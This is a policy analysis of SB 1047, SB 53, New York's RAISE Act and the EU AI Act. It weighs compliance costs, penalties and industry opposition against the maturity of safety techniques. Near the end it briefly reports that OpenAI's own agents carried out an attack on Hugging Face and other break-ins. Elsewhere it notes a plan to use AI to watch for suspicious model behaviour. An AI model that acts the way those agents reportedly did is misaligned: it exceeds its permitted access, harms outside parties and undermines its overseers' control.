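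SB 1047 would have required a yearly statement assessing how serious a harm the model could cause, and the risk that the developer might follow its whole protocol and still fail to prevent such a harm. The statement would also have had to explain how the signing officer had checked compliance. Better tests would have made the assessment easier, but lawyers would still have reviewed every sentence because the attorney general could later quote the document in court.

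A developer that withdrew a model in 2029 would have had to keep its records until 2034. An open-weight model may stay publicly available forever, so its developer might have had to keep the records forever too. Storage is cheap, but someone has to keep old documents organised and readable, and hand them over if there is a lawsuit.

The two state laws in force or about to take effect require less. A developer covered by both that releases four models in a year would have to publish four release reports, review its framework once and send each state up to four summaries of internal risks. Both states accept a release report that is part of a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. Large developers already publish system cards, and legislators in both states noted that the major ones already had frameworks. Most of the extra cost is therefore legal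 review.

Developers may also be able to send the internal-risk summaries less often. In California the developer only has to specify another reasonable schedule, while in New York the regulator must agree to it. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises developers to consider asking for a less frequent schedule.

New York's fees and ownership disclosures add to this, and no safety technique would reduce them. If DIGIT cost $10 million a year and five large developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $2 million. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A developer that fails to file its ownership disclosure can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any fees it owes.

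### Employee reporting channels

SB 1047 and SB 53 both prohibit developers from silencing or punishing employees who report certain dangers or violations to the authorities. Both also require an anonymous internal reporting channel, though SB 53 requires it only of large developers. Whoever runs the channel must update the person who reported every month and the company's officers and directors every quarter. SB 1047 would have required the developer to keep records from the channel for seven years.

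The two texts differ most in whom they protect. SB 1047 covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm, as well as ordinary employees. SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 removed contractors.

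If a covered employee in California shows that making a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. Developers therefore have to document ordinary personnel decisions carefully, and better model testing would not reduce that work.

Some developers would pay for a reporting channel even if no law required one. In early 2026, Anthropic gave its employees more ways to report breaches of its voluntary safety policy, and a way to ask informally about possible ones. For such a company, the legal requirement probably adds little beyond notices, deadlines and the risk of a lawsuit.

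### When better methods make drafting cheaper

Better safety techniques would reduce one part of the paperwork. In a letter to a California Assembly committee, Anthropic (2024) said its leaders, including its chief executive, spent months on its first Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risk. They still found many ambiguities when they applied the policy to a product launch.

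Some of that work was the ordinary effort of getting executives to agree, but the drafters also had to decide which test results should count as dangerous and which safeguards should follow. If the methods had been settled, they could have copied much of this from a standard. The drafting also continued after the first policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

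The potential saving is small for a frontier developer. If ten people who each cost $500,000 a year spent half their time on a policy for six months, the policy would cost $1.25 million. Anthropic called its policy "a reasonable burden" for any company able to train a model covered by SB 1047.

The kind of office automation Ohm predicts could cut paperwork costs more than safety techniques could. A language model can draft a release report from test results, check it against the statute and find the passages that a new version changes.

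Anthropic (2026) plans to keep central records of its critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Such a system would be both a safety technique and an office tool, since it could help prevent harm and make it easier to produce records for a regulator.

Someone would still have to check the drafting tool's output. SB 53 and RAISE prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that published the tool's draft without reading it would have trouble using that exception.

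### What disclosure can cost

A safety plan can reveal how a developer trains and protects its models. SB 53 and RAISE let the developer redact parts of the plan to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. But the developer must say what kind of information it removed and why, so engineers and lawyers have to review the sensitive passages together.

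Better techniques can raise the cost of disclosure, because an effective method is worth more to a competitor than a poor one. Anthropic left some details out of its first paper on weapons filters to protect the system, and a developer writing a framework has the same reason to be careful about what it publishes.

Legislators can reduce disclosure costs without new technology by limiting who sees a document. According to the California legislative analysis, an amendment to SB 53 removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries sent to the state confidential. California and New York also exempt incident reports from public-records requests.

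Large developers must still publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. A developer that tests thoroughly may have to publish alarming findings while a competitor that tested very little publishes reassuring ones. Better tests could worsen this problem for the first company to adopt them. If every developer used the same reliable test, though, customers could compare models fairly, and a developer with a safe model would benefit from publishing its results.

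SB 53 and RAISE penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other laws, and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which may go further than the law requires. Breaking the voluntary policy does not in itself violate SB 53. But the law's ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it could apply to a misleading claim in either document.

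### The rewriting of Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's experience with its voluntary policy shows how much pressure a public commitment can create even when no law enforces it. The 2023 version committed the company to stricter safeguards once its models reached certain levels of dangerous capability, and implied that Anthropic would pause if those safeguards weren't ready.

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. It also turned protection against theft by state hackers, at RAND's SL4, into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, and set public goals that it said were not "hard commitments".

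Anthropic gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time the results came in. It also thought that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards it would need later, and that governments were moving slowly. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

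In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next important thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect those models against state-backed attackers in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something with a similar effect, such as releasing models only in very limited settings. He also worries that rigid commitments take safety staff away from more important work and encourage people to satisfy the letter of a rule.

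But he credits the old policy for Anthropic's resistance to jailbreaks. Filters against weapons questions needed cooperation from many busy teams, and he believes the company would not have achieved the same robustness without a very similar policy. A commitment that takes a lot of effort to keep can therefore be working as intended.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid concluding that a model was dangerous, since that conclusion could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund list this among the company's reasons for the change. They report that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's commitments as a result, even though the old policy had an escape clause in case competitors didn't take similar precautions. On balance, they think it is better to admit such limits than to leave in place a promise the company won't keep.

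Clearer tests and cheaper security would have removed much of this pressure, though not the pressure from competitors. So the cost of keeping a promise can depend heavily on safety techniques, even when the cost of publishing it does not. A company that backs out of a promise still has to explain itself in public and may lose people's trust.

SB 53 adds less to that pressure than it may seem, because a developer can still abandon its safety commitments as long as it publishes a justification. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that the law ensures that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly".

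### The penalties compared

SB 1047 capped its main penalty at 10% of the market price of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for each violation after the first. Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

The table applies the rules to the shutdown example's hypothetical developer, which earns $36.5 billion a year, and assumes the developer spent $1 billion on computing to train its model. The amounts for the original RAISE Act come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

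| Rules | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for each later violation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $100 million | $300 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | $10 million | $30 million |
| RAISE Act, final text | $1 million | $3 million |
| EU AI Act | About $1.1 billion | About $1.1 billion |

This developer earns $1 million in about 14 minutes and the amount of the maximum European fine in 11 days. Its maximum penalties would reach $100 million only after 100 violations of SB 53, or 34 of the final RAISE Act.

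SB 1047's penalties would have grown with the cost of training runs. For a first violation, the developer of a model that just met the bill's $100 million cost threshold would have risked a $10 million penalty, and the developer of a model with a $25 billion training run would have risked $2.5 billion. The attorney general could also have sought damages, punitive damages and legal fees, and developers couldn't have used contracts to pass the liability on to their users.

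SB 53 differs from SB 1047 by design. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that Wiener described the newer bill as a shift from liability towards transparency. The legislature also cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it.

Better safety techniques affect how likely a developer is to pay a penalty, but they don't change the maximum penalty. Under SB 53 and RAISE, a large developer can be penalised for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or not following its own framework. Better techniques matter mainly for the last of these, and only if the developer has promised something technically difficult in its framework.

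### Enforcement before any harm

The maximum penalties under SB 1047 would have applied only to a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. But the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction over any violation, so a judge could have ordered a developer to improve its protocol or stop a release before the model had hurt anyone.

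Anthropic had objected to an earlier draft that allowed large penalties even when no harm had occurred. It argued that researchers were still working out the best practices, so the state might require measures that were burdensome or didn't work. It wanted enforcement before harm occurred to be limited to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks. The final text partly adopted this limit for penalties but kept the wider power to seek injunctions.

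An injunction could easily have cost more than a penalty. If a new model would earn $100 million a week, a ten-week delay would cost $1 billion, ten times the maximum first penalty in the example above. The length of the delay would depend on the violation. A developer that had failed to publish its protocol could fix the problem in days, but one with inadequate safeguards would have to build better ones first. Better safety techniques would reduce the cost of injunctions over inadequate safeguards by making them less likely and shorter.

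The European Commission can fine a developer for a negligent violation that has hurt nobody, and it can restrict or withdraw a model. SB 53 and RAISE also allow penalties before any harm, but neither lists an injunction among the attorney general's remedies when a developer violates its duties on documents, statements and incident reports. The quality of a developer's techniques therefore matters more in the EU.

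### When test results become evidence

Better safeguards reduce legal exposure by making harm less likely, but better tests can increase it by creating evidence that the developer knew about a danger. The expected cost of liability is roughly the chance of harm, times the chance that a court holds the developer liable for it, times what the developer would have to pay.

The table uses hypothetical figures for a model that could cause harm for which a court would award $1 billion.

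| What the developer does | Chance of harm | Chance of liability after harm | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the danger with a weak test and releases the model | 1% | 30% | $3 million |
| Finds the danger with a better test and releases the model anyway | 1% | 90% | $9 million |
| Finds the danger and adds a safeguard that prevents nine-tenths of the harm | 0.1% | 60% | $0.6 million |

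With the better test, the developer's exposure triples if it ignores the result and falls by 80% if it acts on the result. In general, if a test doubles the chance that the developer is held liable for a harm, the developer has to more than halve the chance of that harm to reduce its exposure. That may be impossible if tests improve faster than safeguards.

California courts have punished companies for ignoring their own tests. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), an appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and Ford could have fixed it cheaply. SB 1047 allowed punitive damages under the same part of California's Civil Code, which now covers conscious disregard for other people's safety. A test report that a developer had read and ignored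 would be strong evidence of such disregard.

A developer might therefore prefer not to know. The closest real example is Anthropic's reluctance to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, although the company was worried about expensive safeguards and a pause rather than litigation. SB 1047's testing duty left little room for deliberate ignorance, but SB 53 lets a developer promise only modest testing in its framework, which makes it easier to avoid finding out.

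## How much of the opposition better techniques could have removed

Some opponents of SB 1047 complained in detail about immature safety techniques, as we would expect if those techniques made the bill expensive to comply with. Others objected to things that better techniques could not change, such as a state making rules they thought Congress should make. The opponents' letters, the positions companies took on later laws, and the conditions some opponents set for accepting stricter rules help show how large each group was.

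### Complaints about immature science

Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents San Jose in Congress, argued that the bill had come too early. In a letter to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that developers would have to follow guidance from industry and NIST "which does not yet exist". No standardised evaluation could confirm whether a model could cause a critical harm, yet the bill tied developers' liability to the missing guidance. In a later letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, House Science Committee Democrats called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge".

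Meta had made a similar complaint in June 2024. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the kind of safety testing in the bill, according to the Washington Examiner. *Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024) reports that he also thought developers would be liable for events they could not prevent.

In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wrote that letting the state enforce technical standards before any harm had occurred might make sense "in a more mature industry where best practices are known", but not yet in AI. It wanted developers to choose their own precautions and to share liability if flaws in their safety protocols contributed to a catastrophe. People who doubted the risks could then skip precautions but would risk being held liable.

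### Complaints about who should regulate, and what

In a May 2024 letter published by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), ten trade associations opposed an early draft. They called some requirements "impractical, if not technically infeasible", which is a complaint about techniques. They also objected to criminal penalties, a new state agency, identity checks on cloud customers, and inconsistency with federal policy. By 23 August, after several amendments, the *Floor Alert* (2024) from the California Chamber of Commerce and its coalition was telling legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. The trade association NetChoice (2024) and its co-signatories thought amendments could not help because the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

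The coalition compared a model's developer to an engine maker required to guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car around its engine. Anthropic replied to this kind of comparison in its July letter. It wrote that courts rightly don't blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist's plans, because the manufacturer can't prevent them, but that a developer can in principle train a model to refuse. Who is right depends partly on how well safeguards work, so better safeguards would make the engine comparison less convincing and strengthen the case for holding developers responsible.

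OpenAI (2024) did not object that tests were immature. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Wiener that weapons risks are a matter of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists. He also feared engineers and companies would leave California. OpenAI named three bills in Congress that it supported, which would have backed the federal AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to test a model.

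Andreessen Horowitz raised the lack of standard safety metrics in one paragraph of a 14-page letter and spent far more space on start-ups, penalties and the Constitution. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a state may not burden trade between states out of proportion to the local benefit, and the firm considered the bill's benefit to California "essentially nil". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the requirements were premature and duplicated federal work, and it worried about small businesses that use open models. Google told legislators that the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

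In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so he thought it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

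### Twenty-five objections

Many of the letters repeat each other. The September letter from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) asking for a veto has passages that match the August floor alert almost word for word. The table therefore lists each objection once, however many opponents made it. For Meta and Google, it relies on passages journalists quoted from their letters.

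This classification is original to this reference. It is based on a hypothetical in which, by 2024, developers had cheap, accurate tests and safeguards that most experts accepted, while the bill stayed the same. An objection is "answered" if it would then have had no force, and "partly" answered if it would have been weaker. The last column shows where a reasonable reader could disagree.

| Objection | Raised by | Would better techniques answer it? | Other reading |
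|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed tests, benchmarks or guidance exist | Meta, Lofgren, Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz, trade groups | Answered | |
| Early rules would lock in poor practices | Anthropic | Answered | |
| The state could enforce technical standards before any harm | Anthropic | Partly | Answered |
| Auditors have no settled standard to apply | Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic | Partly | Answered |
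| "Reasonable" and other key terms are too vague | Andreessen Horowitz, trade groups | Partly | |
| Developers would answer for other people's misuse | Meta, Lofgren, trade groups | Partly | Not answered |
| Developers would stop releasing open models | Meta, Lofgren, Andreessen Horowitz, U.S. Chamber, trade groups | Partly | |
| Start-ups and small firms would suffer | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, U.S. Chamber, trade groups | Partly | |
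| The thresholds measure size, not danger | Newsom, trade groups | Partly | Not answered |
| The bill rests on too little evidence or neglects known harms | Lofgren, Google, Newsom | Partly | Not answered |
| AI companies and investment would go elsewhere | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Lofgren, Andreessen Horowitz, trade groups | Partly | Not answered |
| The federal government should make these rules | OpenAI, U.S. Chamber, trade groups | Not answered | |
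| The law should regulate uses, not models | Newsom, Andreessen Horowitz, trade groups | Not answered | |
| The bill is unconstitutional | Andreessen Horowitz | Not answered | |
| Existing law already punishes the worst misuse | Andreessen Horowitz, trade groups | Not answered | |
| The penalties are too harsh | Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic, trade groups | Not answered | Partly |
| A new state agency would have too much power | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz, trade groups | Not answered | |
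| Kill switches would endanger businesses built on a model | Lofgren, Andreessen Horowitz, trade groups | Not answered | Partly |
| Cloud companies should not have to identify customers | Anthropic, trade groups | Not answered | |
| Incident reports are too hurried or ill-defined | Anthropic, trade groups | Not answered | Partly |
| The employee-reporting rules go too far | Anthropic, trade groups | Not answered | |
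| Confidential information could leak from reports | Andreessen Horowitz, trade groups | Not answered | |
| The definition of critical harm is too broad | Anthropic, trade groups | Not answered | |
| The bill would cost the state too much | Trade groups | Not answered | |
| Rules on pricing don't belong in a safety bill | Anthropic | Not answered | |

In some disputed cases, whether better techniques would have removed the opposition depends on what the opponents really objected to. Anthropic objected to early enforcement but accepted that it might suit a mature industry, so better techniques might have fully answered that objection. But Anthropic also distrusted a new agency with no experience of building models, and better tests would not have given the agency that experience. Durable safeguards would have meant fewer harmful copies of a model, but the trade groups thought the blame for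 misuse belonged to the wrongdoer, however good the safeguards were.

The size threshold is harder to classify. With better evaluations, legislators could have used computing power only to decide which models to test, and applied the strict duties to those that testing showed to be dangerous. That would have met much of Newsom's complaint, but it would also have required rewriting the bill.

The next table shows how the disputed cases change the result.

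| Reading | Answered | Partly | Not answered | Share removed if "partly" counts as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against better techniques in every disputed case | 2 | 5 | 18 | 18% |
| Main classification | 2 | 9 | 14 | 26% |
| For better techniques in every disputed case | 4 | 10 | 11 | 36% |

Better techniques would therefore have removed between a fifth and just over a third of the objections. This measure is crude because it gives Anthropic's complaint about pricing rules as much weight as OpenAI's demand for federal regulation. A longer letter also adds more objections to the count without necessarily showing stronger opposition.

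Counting critics instead of objections gives a slightly higher figure. Immature science was the leading complaint, or close to it, for three of the nine main critics (Lofgren, Meta and Anthropic). Two more, the U.S. Chamber and Newsom, included it among their objections. OpenAI, Google, Andreessen Horowitz and the trade coalition mainly objected to other things. Better techniques might have persuaded three of the nine critics, or five at most.

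Anthropic changed its mind about the bill after it was amended, although the science of AI safety had not matured in the meantime. On 21 August, four weeks after its first letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Legislators had dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, narrowed the scope for enforcement before harm occurred, and removed the threat of prosecution for perjury. Anthropic thought the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

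### What happened when legislators dropped the technical duties

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act leave out most of the duties whose cost depends on safety techniques. Dropping a duty to test saves a developer at least as much as a perfect, free test would. If opponents had objected mainly to those duties, most of the opposition should have disappeared.

| Rules | Technical duties | Supported or accepted | Opposed or had reservations |
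|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, after the August amendments | Kept | Anthropic and Elon Musk, cautiously | Google, Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, trade groups |
| SB 53 | Mostly dropped | Anthropic; Meta, with reservations | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz |
| RAISE Act | Mostly dropped | Anthropic and OpenAI, when Hochul signed it | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Mostly absent, but yearly audits | Anthropic, OpenAI | TechNet |
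| Safety chapter of the EU Code | Kept | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Meta |

The positions on SB 1047 come mostly from Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Meta's change of position is the best evidence that the technical duties mattered to the opposition. It had attacked SB 1047 for demanding tests that didn't exist, but a year later its spokesman described SB 53 as a step towards balanced regulation.

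OpenAI changed its position much less. It told Newsom in 2025 that AI companies should have to comply only with federal standards, according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some of California's AI bills might violate the Commerce Clause, an objection it had also made to SB 1047. Neither objection depends on how much testing a law requires.

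OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and also asked for federal legislation. Leading the Future, a political fund that Andreessen Horowitz helps to finance, had already announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the Act's sponsor in the State Assembly. The bill still included the ban on risky releases at that time, so the campaign shows little about how Andreessen Horowitz would have responded to the final version.

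This comparison can't isolate the effect of better techniques, because SB 53 also dropped the audits, the shutdown duty and most of the legal exposure, and exempted smaller companies from most of the duties. Meta may have cared about any of these changes more than about tests. All the changes together won over perhaps one major opponent fully or almost fully, and left two others arguing for federal rules. Better techniques alone would probably have removed less of the opposition.

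The votes in the California Legislature show a similar pattern. The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. After a summer of lobbying, the Senate approved the final text 30 to 9 and the Assembly approved it 48 to 16, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The amendments that won over Anthropic came before these final votes, so opposition grew while the bill became milder. SB 53 passed its first Senate vote 37 to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025)), close to the result of the first vote on SB 1047.

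Companies' behavior in Europe is some evidence that technical duties don't explain the opposition. OpenAI and Google signed the Code's safety chapter after opposing a Californian bill that required much the same. xAI signed the safety chapter but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. When Meta refused the whole Code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the AI Act. But Article 55 of the Act binds all these companies whether or not they sign, so signing the Code shows much less than supporting the law would.

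### Conditions for accepting stricter rules

Anthropic expected its objection to prescriptive rules to be temporary. Its August 2024 letter argued that a prescriptive framework, like those for aircraft and cars, could make more sense once best practices were better established, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years", which would be between August 2026 and August 2027.

By late 2026, Anthropic's condition was perhaps half met, because the practices had matured unevenly. Filters that block questions about weapons had become far cheaper, but Anthropic's own capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, and METR could not get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol.

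The trade groups set a condition too. In May 2024 they asked legislators to let NIST finish its work, after which protocols tied to its standards "could be considered". NIST published draft guidance in July, and in August the coalition cited it as proof that the federal government was already acting and asked for a national approach instead of SB 1047. SIIA and CTA (2024) similarly told Newsom that measurement science was still in its infancy and that federal experts should therefore develop it. Even if the groups meant their condition in May, by August they also wanted the approach to be national, and they were using progress on standards as a reason for California not to act.

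Anthropic argued that the immature science was a reason not to write detailed rules too early, but also a reason to push developers to invest in safety research as well as in more powerful models. If courts would judge a company partly by its safety protocol, the company would have a reason to improve its methods. On this argument, waiting for better techniques before passing a law would slow their development.

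OpenAI's position shifted most visibly in 2026. It supported SB 315 in Illinois, and on 9 September Reuters reported that it was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Better techniques don't explain this shift well, because OpenAI had just paused some of its training over inadequate safeguards, and three weeks later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Incidents fit the timing better. The Reuters report came 51 days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The company was also investigating other break-ins by its models, and politicians had begun to demand answers. A company in that position may be more worried and needs to look responsible, so it has reasons to ask for regulation whatever the state of its techniques.

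OpenAI asked for national rules in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the pressure for them grew as California, New York and Illinois passed separate laws. In September, it wanted the national rules to be mandatory, which was new. Its preference for one federal standard probably explains why it turned to Congress, and the incidents probably explain why it did so that month. Neither reason required any progress in safety techniques.

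### Were these the real reasons?

These estimates all assume that opponents meant what they wrote. Wiener said in June 2024 that some people in the technology industry oppose any regulation of AI, however narrow. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters that companies were frightened because "liability is alien to tech". If he was right, complaints about missing benchmarks were mostly a respectable way to oppose liability, and the same companies would have found another argument if the benchmarks had been better.

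Some evidence supports this view. Korte and Gardiner report that Meta and Google had mostly let trade groups speak for them, and wrote to officials only when the bill was advancing with little resistance. Developers also objected to being legally required to do things they had already promised to do. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all voluntarily committed to testing their models for safety, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. An analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

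Some of the developers' staff disagreed with their employers. Employees at leading AI companies signed a statement calling it "feasible and appropriate" for these companies to test for severe harms and use reasonable safeguards, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

However, a company can sincerely support a test and still not want a court to judge it by that test. Under SB 1047, a confusing test result could have become evidence against the developer. A developer that trusted its tests would have had less to fear. CalMatters reports that the companies' letters to legislators also concentrated on testing and safety duties and said little about whistleblower protections. That would make sense if the technical duties worried them most, although few companies would want to be seen attacking whistleblowers.

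Anthropic's behaviour is the best evidence against the claim that opponents' stated objections were a pretext. It listed its objections, legislators met about half of them, and its position changed roughly in proportion. The trade groups did not change their position, but the amendments did not meet most of their objections, so we can't tell from their letters whether they would have changed it if legislators had met more of them.

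Objections that were only pretexts can only lower the estimate. If half of the opposition that better techniques seem able to remove was insincere, the range falls from 18–36% to 9–18%. There is no good way to measure the insincere share, and it surely differs between a congresswoman who had studied the subject for years and a company with a product to protect.

### One governor's decision

Winning over some opponents might not have saved the bill from Newsom's veto. An override needs two-thirds of each house, or 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. In the final votes, the bill reached that threshold in the Senate but fell six votes short in the Assembly. California legislators also almost never override a governor.

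Newsom disagreed with opponents who saw no problem to solve, and thought a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. OpenAI's main objection therefore failed to persuade him, or at least he didn't want to rely on it. But his complaint about evidence was close to Lofgren's. Both wrote of the need "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", so Newsom's staff may have drawn on her letters.

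Better science could therefore have affected the veto more than the number of objections suggests. If reliable tests had existed in 2024, Lofgren would have lost her main argument, and Newsom could not easily have complained that the bill lacked an empirical basis. A veto would have been much harder to defend if those tests had also shown that some models were close to enabling mass casualties, though easier if the results had been reassuring.

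The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, doesn't believe Newsom thought the bill was not comprehensive enough, and notes that he was heavily lobbied. Newsom had also warned against over-regulation at a San Francisco summit in May 2024, before most of the letters arrived. His signing of SB 53 a year after the veto supports some of this doubt. He had objected to a threshold based on computing power, but SB 53 uses the same figure of 10^26 operations and also takes no account of whether customers use a model in high-risk settings.

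The two objections Newsom stressed most in 2024 did not stop him from signing a bill in 2025, though he may have thought a crude threshold acceptable for a law that mainly requires disclosure, and by then he also had his working group's report. The bills differed mainly in how much they required of developers and how much a violation could cost them. With better techniques, SB 1047 would have cost less to comply with, but its requirements would have been the same. Google, Meta and OpenAI would still have had reasons to ask for a veto, and Newsom would more likely than not have given them one. To meet the objections in his veto message, Wiener would have had to cover smaller models and regulate how people use them, which would have made the bill broader, while the one Newsom eventually signed was narrower.
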